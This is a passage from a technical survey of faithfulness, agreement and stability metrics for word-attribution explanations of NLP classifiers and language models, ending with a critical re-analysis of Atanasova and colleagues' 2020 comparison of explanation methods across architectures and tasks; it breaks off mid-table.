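AOPC averages the change in a model's output as the words of an input are removed one after another in a given order. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) defines comprehensiveness as the AOPC when the highest-ranked word is removed first, and sufficiency as the AOPC when the lowest-ranked word is removed first. *ERASER* instead averages over five cut-offs, the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, so two papers can both report "comprehensiveness" on different scales.

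The toy classifier from the previous section, 0.7 (superb OR brilliant) + 0.3 funny, shows how the scores behave. If we remove "superb", then "brilliant", then "funny", the total drop in output after each removal is 0, 0.7 and 1, which averages 0.57. The table gives the results for three rankings, with the tie between "superb" and "brilliant" broken arbitrarily.

| Ranking, most important word first | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
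|---|---|---|
| superb, brilliant, funny (Shapley values) | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| funny, superb, brilliant (occlusion) | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| superb, funny, brilliant | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The last ranking makes little sense because it puts two interchangeable words at opposite ends. It still has the best possible sufficiency, because one of the words stays in the text until the final step and keeps the output high, but it has the worst possible comprehensiveness.

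A different test, *infidelity*, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, uses the scores themselves and ignores the ranking. It adds up the scores of whatever was changed and compares the total with the actual drop:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here φ is the list of scores and I is a random change to the input. If each change removes one word of the toy review, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.08. So occlusion does better on infidelity, while the Shapley values do better on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

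The reversals in the toy example reflect a more general result. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of these three scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle several questions, including what an explanation implies about the model and which altered inputs are a fair test of that implication.

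### Scores for agreement and stability

*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same n words. It takes every pair of words and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order. With C pairs in the same order and D in opposite orders,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. "Great movie for a great nap!" has 21 pairs of tokens. SHAP and Gradient order 9 pairs the same way and 10 in opposite ways, and SHAP ties the other 2, so tau is −0.05. Much of the disagreement comes from "nap", without which tau would be 0.33.

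Tau counts a swap between "for" and "a" as heavily as a swap between "great" and "nap", which isn't how people read explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable. *Top-k overlap*, which the paper calls feature agreement, follows from this:

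$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|\text{top}_k(A) \cap \text{top}_k(B)|}{k}$$

On the nap review, SHAP's top three words are "movie" and both occurrences of "great". Gradient's are "nap", "movie" and the second "great". They share two of the three words, so the overlap is 0.67. Some papers instead report the *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of shared words by the number that appear in either set, here 2/4, or 0.5. Longer texts have less overlap by chance. The top k words of two random rankings of n words have an expected overlap of k/n, which is 0.43 for three words out of seven but only 0.03 for three out of a hundred.

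For input stability, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, use the *top-word flip rate*. They alter each text slightly, for example with a typo, a synonym or a round trip through German translation, and count how often the highest-scoring word changes:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{top}_1(x_i) \neq \text{top}_1(\tilde{x}_i)\big]$$

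M is the number of texts, and $\tilde{x}_i$ is the altered version of $x_i$. The bold 1 equals 1 for a change and 0 otherwise. A second version of the score leaves out texts whose predicted label changed. The flip rate is easy to understand but coarse, because two words with nearly equal scores can trade places after a trivial edit. The formula also identifies words by position, so a word that only moved after a deletion or shuffle counts as a flip unless the words are matched up again. Zhang and colleagues, who used the flip rate to compare encoders with decoders, therefore also report the Jaccard similarity of the top five words.

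Retraining stability needs a score for a whole group of models. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert propose the *mean correlation with the mean explanation* in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (2025). They fine-tuned a French encoder 200 times with different seeds and kept the 100 most accurate models, among which the best and worst did not differ significantly in accuracy. Each model m then gives a list of word scores for the same text. In the version that Loncour and colleagues use, each list is compared with the average of all the others:

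$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m}\rho\big(a_s,\ \bar{a}_{-s}\big)$$

Here m is the number of models, $a_s$ is the list from the model with seed s, $\bar{a}_{-s}$ is the average of the remaining lists, and ρ is Pearson's correlation. Leaving out the model's own list matters when there are few seeds, because unrelated lists would otherwise correlate at about 1/√m with their mean, which is 0.5 for four models. Bogaert and colleagues instead leave out a tenth of the models at a time. They also compute a confidence interval by converting each correlation with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which makes the values roughly normal, taking the mean plus or minus two standard errors, and converting back.

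This score ignores some differences. If one retrained model gives every word 0.1 more importance than another, their correlation is still 1. Bogaert and colleagues accept this because the alternative they tested, a signal-to-noise ratio, missed cases where words swapped places. They also recommend looking at box plots of the individual words.

A list's correlation with the mean across seeds is higher than the similarity between lists from two individual models. With many seeds, if two lists correlate at r on average, each correlates with the mean at roughly √r. A score of 0.7 therefore means that lists from two retrained models typically correlate at only about 0.5, which is the more relevant number for a user who has trained just one model.

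### Why raw faithfulness scores mislead across models

Tau, overlap and the two stability scores each have a fixed best value, which identical explanations reach: 0 for the flip rate and 1 for the others. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have no such value, and comparing their raw scores across tasks can mislead. *ERASER* reports that on natural language inference, LIME had a sufficiency of 0.389 and random word scores had 0.487. Lower is better, so LIME did better than chance. But random word scores had a sufficiency of 0.122 on a fact-checking dataset, which would make them look far more faithful than LIME on natural language inference.

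Edin and colleagues show that the problem arises even between two very simple models on the same input. Both models have four features, each present, and both output 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Since the models are linear, their weights are the correct explanation, and no other could be more faithful. The table shows the total drop in output after each removal.

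| Model and order of removal | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, highest weight first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| f₂, highest weight first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| f₁, lowest weight first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| f₂, lowest weight first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect, but f₁ scores worse than f₂ on comprehensiveness (0.75 versus 0.90) and on sufficiency. The scores differ only because f₂ relies mostly on one feature, so its output falls sooner.

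Interactions between features also affect comprehensiveness scores. Edin and colleagues compare a model that computes 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄) with one that replaces each OR with AND. An exhaustive search over removal orders gives an AOPC between 0.325 and 0.6 for the OR model and between 0.65 and 0.925 for the AND model, so even the worst ranking for the AND model has higher comprehensiveness than the best ranking for the OR model.

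The highest achievable AOPC varies just as much between real models. On short Yelp reviews, it averaged around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model fine-tuned on Yelp. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for that RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared such scores across models, including some that examined whether a training method makes models easier to explain. A training method that makes a model rely on fewer words would raise comprehensiveness without making any explanation more faithful.

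### Normalised AOPC

Their remedy is to place each score between the lowest and highest AOPC that any removal order could achieve for the same model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

This formula comes from the paper's algorithm. The paper's displayed equation has the upper limit in the numerator, which would make every score zero or negative. For the linear models, the limits are the averages in the table above. The model f₁ gets (0.75 − 0.50)/(0.75 − 0.50) = 1, and f₂ gets (0.90 − 0.35)/(0.90 − 0.35) = 1. Normalised sufficiency is 0 for both, which is also the best possible score.

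A ranking that scores 1 does at least as well on this test as any other, but it may still be wrong. On the toy review, the Shapley ranking has a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 and the occlusion ranking has 0.75. But the odd ranking that separates "superb" from "brilliant" still has the best normalised sufficiency.

Edin and colleagues used twelve publicly available models based on BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), RoBERTa and GPT-2, each fine-tuned on one of five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 for sentiment, AG News for news topics, and SNLI for natural language inference. They applied eight explanation methods: attention, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and DecompX, which follows each token's contribution through all the components of a transformer. They used 400 texts from SST-2 and 1,000 from each of the other datasets.

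They then ranked the models by faithfulness, once with raw scores and once with normalised scores, and ranked the methods in the same way. The table gives Kendall's tau between the raw and normalised rankings, so a low value means that normalisation changed the order a lot.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
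| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalisation changed the ranking of models far more than the ranking of methods, except for sufficiency on SNLI. The most striking tau, 0.25 for AG News, comes from only three models, and swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of three lowers tau from 1 to 0.33. The Yelp and SST-2 sufficiency results, 0.47 and 0.43, are probably better evidence.

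The methods mostly kept their order because, for one model and one text, normalisation subtracts a constant and divides by another, which can't change which method comes first. It can change the order only in an average over many texts, because it gives more weight to texts where the limits are close together. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend normalising whenever a comparison involves more than one model, even if the models differ only in their random seed, and say that raw scores are fine for ranking methods on a single model.

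Some differences between models remain after normalisation. On Yelp reviews, all eight methods had much higher normalised comprehensiveness for a BERT model than for a RoBERTa model, both fine-tuned on IMDB. DecompX, the best method, scored 0.75 on the BERT model and 0.44 on the RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions that most methods share, such as the assumption that words contribute independently, but they didn't test this. They compared only one model of each kind, so the gap could as easily come from the training run as from the architecture.

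Computing a raw AOPC takes N forward passes for N words, but finding its exact limits requires comparing all N! removal orders, or about 479 million for twelve words. The output depends only on which words are missing, so a program that stored its results would need just 2ᴺ passes (4,096 for twelve words), but that is still too many for a long review. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with *beam search*, which builds removal orders one word at a time and keeps only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B·N² passes. They double B until the limits stop changing.

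A beam of 5 was enough for most datasets. With BERT on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the search took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. AG News needed a beam of 1,000, or about 1.4 million passes by the same formula for a typical 37-word story. Edin and colleagues speculate that words in these stories interact so strongly that their effect shows only when several are removed together. The limits can be reused for every method tested on the same model and texts. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) has since applied normalised AOPC to six large models, though with only seven prompts.

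### Keeping the number of words equal

Deleting words outright is crude, and it uses only their ranking. Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024 that uses the scores directly. It treats each score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that word, and sets the embeddings of the other words to zero. If Δ is the resulting change in the model's output and Δ₀ is the change when every embedding is zero, then

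$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Soft-NS is the soft version of sufficiency, and Soft-NC is the soft version of comprehensiveness. In Soft-NC, a word's score is its probability of being removed. Higher is better for both metrics. The change in output is the *Hellinger distance* between the model's next-token probabilities before and after words are removed. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

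Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out a flaw. The expected share of words kept equals the average score, so a method that gives generally high scores keeps more of the text and tends to get a better Soft-NS. They demonstrate this on IMDB reviews with Llama:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
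|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Gradient saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Input×Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing blanks out a token's representation inside the model and measures the effect. Random scores rank second on Soft-NS, so it can't be a sound measure of faithfulness. The problem is less obvious for Soft-NC, where random scores do no better than most methods.

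Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 60 per cent of the words on average and the second keeps 42 per cent. With π = 0.6, α is 0.5 for the second method, which turns its scores into 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so both methods get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

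They ran this on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. On the classification datasets they also ran two older tests, which record how often the predicted label flips as words are deleted or added back in order of importance. The best methods on average were:

| Test | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected Soft-NS | DeepLIFT 0.505; Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients 0.504 | Input×Gradient and gradient saliency 0.467; Value Zeroing 0.463 |
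| Corrected Soft-NC | Grad-ELLM 0.919; DeepLIFT 0.887; Input×Gradient and gradient saliency 0.878 | Grad-ELLM 0.520; DeepLIFT 0.517; Value Zeroing 0.516 |
| Deletion (higher is better) | Value Zeroing 0.286; Grad-ELLM 0.284; attention 0.276 | Attention 0.302; Value Zeroing 0.283; Grad-ELLM 0.271 |
| Insertion (lower is better) | DeepLIFT 0.142; Input×Gradient 0.144; Value Zeroing 0.150 | Gradient saliency 0.140; DeepLIFT 0.142; Input×Gradient 0.143 |

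No method scores best in every case. Random scores now come last on corrected Soft-NS, as they should. But on corrected Soft-NC, they still beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent on Llama, and they beat Input×Gradient and gradient saliency on Mistral. Most methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5.

Grad-ELLM's first place on Soft-NC is weaker evidence than it appears. On Llama, it depends on one dataset, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), where scores range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while all scores on the other four datasets are below 0.82. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing and attention move from near the bottom of the average ranking to the top, and Grad-ELLM falls to fourth. Huang and Chan also used the number of layers that gave Grad-ELLM its best score for each model and dataset, but ran most of the competing methods with default settings. Grad-ELLM also came first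 on Soft-NC with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, but only by 0.420 to attention's 0.416.

The correction makes methods comparable on one model, but not across models. The BoolQ scores were 0.40 to 0.50 on Mistral, about a quarter of those on Llama. Dividing by Δ₀ should put the scores on a common scale, but it fails when removing some of the words changes a model's output more than removing all of them.

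### The objection that removing words creates unnatural texts

All these faithfulness tests rely on how a model responds to texts such as "movie a nap", or to having half its embeddings set to zero. A fine-tuned classifier has rarely seen such inputs, so if its output drops, the cause may be the loss of a word it relied on or the strangeness of the input. Normalising the scores doesn't help, because the limits used for normalising come from the same strange inputs. Edin and colleagues had this problem with GPT-2, which has no mask token. They replaced words with the end-of-text token, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency came out similar, perhaps because an end marker in mid-sentence disrupts the model whichever word it replaces.

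Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the usual version of this objection is too weak. They argue that, for one particular trained model, replacing the words is clearly what caused the drop, and that asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar is asking about a different model.

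People expect word scores to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and we explain a prediction by replacing the word with a mask token. The score then depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in the training data. That output comes largely from pre-training and the random seed, so the score partly reflects them rather than what the model learned from the dictionary. This is a problem for comparing models, because two models can respond differently to mask tokens for reasons unrelated to how they classify reviews.

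One response is to train the model on altered inputs so that they are familiar to it. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text with a random 50 to 95 per cent of the tokens removed, under the original label. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and makes such training part of the definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, a test is valid only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input that the test uses, which would make most published faithfulness scores invalid.

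Retraining works well for someone who is still building a model, but it is less useful for checking a model already in service, because the retrained model may rely on different words. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) raises this objection to F-Fidelity, a method that fine-tunes the model on altered texts before testing its explanations. ROAR and EVAL-X have similar drawbacks. ROAR retrains a model after removing the top-ranked features from the data, so it evaluates large sets of explanations at once rather than single ones. EVAL-X trains a separate model to do the evaluating, and that model may not behave like the one being explained.

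Another reply is that the choice of removal method makes little difference in practice. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) compared deleting words with masking them when measuring sufficiency, and found no differences for models with different pre-training objectives. This gives the reply some support, but deletion and masking both leave the text incomplete, so they could give the same results and both be misleading.

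Basu and Chakraborty tested a less similar pair. They kept the top 20 per cent of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, avoiding tokens that indicate a label. In their example, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", attention picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", while replacement gives "gorgeous a seductive an", which has a more normal length but is hardly natural English.

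They also repeated each test with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and recorded how often the explanation scored better, which they call the win rate. This partly answers the objection, because the random sets produce similarly damaged texts. A win rate of 50 per cent means no better than chance for any model, so it also puts models on a common scale, with less computation than normalised AOPC requires. It doesn't measure how close an explanation is to the best possible one. In the example, the win rate was 92 per cent with deletion and 68 per cent with replacement.

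Across seven decoders with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, switching between deletion and replacement moved attention's win rate across the paper's 55 per cent threshold for positive evidence in 5 of 28 model-dataset pairs. Most gaps between deletion and replacement were small, with a median of 1.7 percentage points on the short texts. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method (attention or gradient) did worse than chance, which a raw comprehensiveness score would not have shown.

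The largest gap between deletion and replacement results changes how two models compare. On natural language inference with deletion, attention had a win rate of 86 per cent for Llama 3.2 and 77 per cent for Qwen 2.5, so it seemed to explain Llama more faithfully. With replacement, Llama's win rate fell to 43 per cent, while Qwen's stayed at 77 per cent. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating the gap as a measure of uncertainty. Here the gap is too large to tell from this test which model attention explains better.

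## What did the study that varied method, architecture and task together find?

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues published what they describe as the first unified comparison of groups of explanation methods across several tasks and architectures. They concluded that gradient-based explanations are best for every model and task they tried, but the raw scores in their appendix support a narrower conclusion.

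### Forty-five models, nine methods

The study covers a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM and the base version of BERT, each trained on three tasks: natural language inference on the *e-SNLI* dataset, sentiment analysis of long film reviews, and sentiment analysis of tweets. In all three datasets, people had marked the words they saw as reasons for the label. For each combination of architecture and task, Atanasova and colleagues trained five models with different seeds (45 in all) and set up five untrained models with random parameters.

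| Task | Training texts | Tokens per text | Tokens people marked | F1, BERT | F1, CNN | F1, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 27 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Film reviews | 1,399 | 835 | 56 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Tweets | 21,983 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

F1 measures how well a model classifies, from 0 to 1, and here it counts every label equally, however rare. (The paper's tables call the film reviews "IMDB", but this is a different and much smaller collection than the usual IMDB dataset.)

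The columns differ in more than architecture. BERT starts with all its layers pre-trained, while the CNN and the LSTM start with only pre-trained word embeddings. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so it can't have processed an average film review in one pass. The LSTM also differs between tasks, because the hyperparameter search selected four layers for e-SNLI and one for the other two tasks.

The study generated explanations with six methods: Shapley value sampling, LIME, occlusion, gradient saliency, Input×Gradient and *guided backpropagation*. Guided backpropagation is gradient saliency, except that negative gradients can't pass back through a ReLU. Each of the three gradient methods appears twice, once with the mean of a token's derivatives and once with their L2 norm, which makes nine variants in total. Random scores serve as a baseline.

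### The five properties

*Human agreement* measures plausibility by comparing the scores with the words that people marked, using average precision. For each marked word, this metric takes the share of marked words in the explanation's ranking down to and including that word, then averages those shares. If people marked two words and the explanation ranks them first and third, the result is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. Random scores get 0.57 on tweets, where people marked about half the words, but 0.08 on film reviews, so the raw numbers aren't comparable across tasks.

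*Confidence indication* is how well the model's predicted probability can be guessed from the explanation, measured by the average error of the guesses. This requires a separate list of scores for each label. For each text, Atanasova and colleagues summed the differences between the predicted label's scores and the other labels' scores, then used a logistic regression to predict the probability from the result. BERT's predicted probabilities are nearly always high, so the regression could do well by always predicting a high one. To correct for this, they also trained it on data with extra copies of the less confident cases. With that correction, the error for BERT on e-SNLI was 0.14 for LIME, 0.16 for Shapley sampling and 0.28 for random scores.

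Shapley values have a built-in advantage here, because they are complete and their sum therefore nearly gives the answer away.

The *faithfulness* test masks from 0 to 100 per cent of the tokens in steps of 10, highest-scoring first, and measures F1 at each step. The faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve. The paper's formula uses the drop in F1, which would make higher scores better. In the reported scores, however, lower is better, and their size is consistent with the average F1 (in per cent) over all the masking steps.

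*Rationale consistency* takes one text and two models of the same architecture, and measures two distances: how much the models' activations differ (the numbers that their internal units produce) and how much their explanations differ. Over many pairs, it then computes Spearman's rank correlation between them:

$$\rho\Big(D\big(M_s(x), M_p(x)\big),\; D\big(\omega^{M_s}_x, \omega^{M_p}_x\big)\Big)$$

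Here $M_s$ and $M_p$ are the two models, x is the text, ω is the explanation scores and D is the distance. This measure differs from retraining stability, because a method that gave every retrained model the same scores would be perfectly stable but would leave no differences between explanations to correlate. The pairs include untrained networks to ensure that some pairs are far apart, so much of a method's correlation might come just from distinguishing trained models from untrained ones. Random scores should give a correlation of about 0, and they did in eight of the nine combinations. For the CNN on film reviews they gave 0.43, which makes that set of results hard to trust.

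*Dataset consistency* does the same with one model and two texts, checking whether texts that produce similar activations also get similar explanations. It uses the 2,000 pairs of texts with the most words in common and 2,000 pairs drawn from the rest.

### The results by factor

The paper's main table summarizes these results as one number between 0 and 1 for each combination of method, architecture and task. The averages below are calculated from that table. The last column excludes the amount of compute each method needs.

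| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM | All | All, cost left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, L2 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gradient saliency, L2 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Gradient saliency, mean | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
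| Occlusion | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Input×Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.16 |

At face value, the explanation method matters far more than the architecture or task. Method averages range from 0.40 to 0.74. Across the nine variants, the average scores are 0.58 for BERT, 0.61 for the LSTM and 0.64 for the CNN, and by task they are 0.57 for film reviews, 0.60 for tweets and 0.66 for e-SNLI. A gradient method came first in seven of the nine combinations of architecture and task, and second to LIME in the other two.

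A method's average score poorly predicts its score for a particular model and task. LIME has the best score of all, 0.809 for BERT on e-SNLI, and the worst, 0.233 for the LSTM on film reviews, which is below random scores. The gap between them is wider than the range of method averages. The LSTM had barely learned to classify the reviews, so there may not have been much to explain. On film reviews, Occlusion scored 0.589 with the LSTM and 0.323 with BERT.

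The strangest result comes from BERT on film reviews, where random scores got 0.517, ahead of Shapley sampling at 0.481 and well ahead of occlusion.

### Compute cost is part of the average

Much of that result comes from how the average is calculated. The paper presents the main table as the mean of the five diagnostic properties, but recalculating it from the appendix reproduces the published numbers only if the amount of compute used is included as a sixth, equally weighted part. The recalculated numbers then match almost exactly in six of the nine combinations and roughly in the other three.

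Random scores take almost no computation, so they get full marks on that criterion. Shapley sampling took the most computation of any method for BERT on film reviews, so it gets zero. Without this criterion, the order of the two reverses for this combination, with Shapley sampling at about 0.58 and random scores at about 0.42. Occlusion still ranks below random scores, at about 0.19.

Across all nine combinations, the lead of Input×Gradient (L2) over Shapley sampling shrinks from 0.18 to about 0.05 if the computation each method needs is left out. Shapley sampling would then come first for the CNN on tweets and for the LSTM on film reviews. Needing less computation is a good reason to choose a method, especially for long texts, but it doesn't make the explanations more faithful.

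### Rescaling hides the differences between architectures

Before averaging, the study rescales each property within each combination of architecture and task:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

The main table rescales scores within each architecture, so the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, however good or bad they are. On e-SNLI, Input×Gradient (L2) had raw faithfulness scores of 37.05 for BERT, 31.55 for the CNN and 37.95 for the LSTM. All three became 1 because each was the best for its architecture. If every explanation of one architecture were twice as good as every explanation of another, the table might not show it.

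So the narrow range of architecture averages, 0.58 to 0.64, mostly reflects how the methods are spread between the best and the worst in each combination. It isn't evidence that architecture matters little. The same goes for the task averages.

Rescaling also turns noise into large differences. For the CNN on tweets, dataset consistency ranged from −0.10 to 0.04, so no method's explanations tracked the activations to any useful degree. Rescaling raised Shapley sampling's score from 0.037 to 0.97, but raised the score for gradient saliency (L2) only from −0.100 to 0.01. That difference alone moves the published average by 0.16.

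Comparisons between methods within one combination of architecture and task are more reliable, because rescaling can't change which method does better on a given property, though it does change how much each property counts in the total.

### Five properties that don't add up to one

Human agreement and faithfulness have equal weight in the average, although Atanasova and colleagues note that human agreement needn't show whether the scores explain the prediction. Their untrained networks show how much the two measures can differ. On film reviews, gradient saliency had a human agreement of 0.108 for the trained LSTMs and 0.106 for the untrained ones, against 0.079 for random scores, so nearly all the agreement above chance was there without training. A position bias could produce this if the LSTM's gradients favour a part of the review where people also marked more words, but the study didn't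 test for one.

The paper also reports that human agreement is always lower for the CNN and the LSTM than for BERT, and presents this as a sign that more accurate models agree more with people. But in its appendix, the CNN scored higher than BERT on tweets with six of the nine variants. The best score there was 0.816 for the CNN and 0.774 for BERT, although BERT was the more accurate classifier.

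On faithfulness alone, the gradient methods with the L2 norm have a large lead on the two tasks with short texts. For BERT on e-SNLI they scored 37 to 38, against 48 for LIME, 55 for occlusion and 56 for both Shapley sampling and random scores. (The last two have the same mean and the same standard deviation to two decimals, 56.05 and 0.71, which looks like a copying error.)

On film reviews, though, the best explanations of BERT and the CNN were no more faithful than random scores by this test. The best method scored 49.05 for BERT and 49.04 for the CNN, with standard deviations across seeds of 9.2 and 5.6, against 49.26 for the random baseline. The LSTM's best score was 35.87, well below the baseline. All three comparisons are uncertain because the appendix gives only one random score per task, and architectures with different F1 scores would respond differently to random masking.

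The poor faithfulness of the removal methods is harder to explain. The CNN's F1 on tweets was 73 before any masking. Masking the tokens each method ranked most important first lowered it to an average of 61 for occlusion, 65 for Shapley sampling and 66 for LIME. All three did less damage than the random baseline, which lowered it to 56.

It is surprising that occlusion didn't beat chance on a test that removes words, since occlusion itself scores words by removing them. All three methods agreed well with people on the same tweets (0.74 to 0.79, against 0.57 for random scores), so their word rankings weren't nonsense. An error in the order of masking could produce this result. Occlusion also sets a token's embedding to zero, whereas the test inserts a mask token, and the CNN might respond differently to the two. The paper doesn't discuss this. Later comparisons have put other methods first,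 which is another reason not to treat the paper's ranking of the methods as settled.

### The mean against the L2 norm

The clearest effect in the study comes from using the L2 norm instead of the mean, a setting that users might not notice. The switch raises the score of Input×Gradient from 0.48 to 0.74 and that of guided backpropagation from 0.40 to 0.74. Once all three gradient methods use the norm, their scores differ by less than 0.02. Someone who compared Input×Gradient using the mean with gradient saliency using the norm would see a large gap and probably attribute it to the methods rather than to this setting.

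Positive and negative derivatives cancelling each other would explain the loss from averaging better than what Atanasova and colleagues suspect, which is that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. Gradient saliency averages just as many values, yet it scores almost as well with the mean (0.71) as with the norm (0.73). This assumes that the study's version of gradient saliency drops the signs before averaging, as common software does by default.

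The BERT results fit this. BERT's layers use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so guided backpropagation has nothing to block and should return the same gradients as gradient saliency. On e-SNLI, the two methods score almost the same with the L2 norm (0.782 and 0.781), but with the mean they score 0.468 and 0.772. If the gradients and the averaging are the same, the obvious remaining difference is how the methods treat signs.

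Dropping the signs can make an explanation worse at indicating the model's confidence. For the CNN, Input×Gradient had a much lower error with the mean than with the norm on all three tasks: 0.15 against 0.23 on e-SNLI, 0.07 against 0.16 on film reviews, and 0.14 against 0.25 on tweets. Although the norm is better for finding the words that matter, the mean can be better for estimating how strongly they support the label in total.

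### Is the CNN explained most faithfully?

In a discussion that centres on e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues report that the CNN has the best faithfulness for seven of the nine variants. They suggest this is because its architecture is simple. In the appendix, the CNN has the best raw score for six variants on e-SNLI, four on tweets and none on film reviews. The LSTM has the best score more often, in 14 of the 27 comparisons, including all nine on film reviews.

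Comparing raw faithfulness scores across models can be misleading. An LSTM that has an F1 of 0.57 before any words are masked can't have a high average F1 under masking, whichever words are masked first, so its explanations look faithful because the model performs poorly.

One rough correction is to divide the area by the model's F1 before masking. Another also allows for the F1 that remains when a model always gives the same label, which is about 0.167 with three balanced labels and 0.333 with two. (The paper lists three labels for the film reviews, but its untrained BERT models had an F1 of 0.333, which fits two.) With all three quantities on the same scale, this gives

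$$\frac{\text{area} - \text{floor}}{\text{starting F1} - \text{floor}}$$

The table applies both corrections to the best method for each model. Lower is better throughout.

| Task | Score | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
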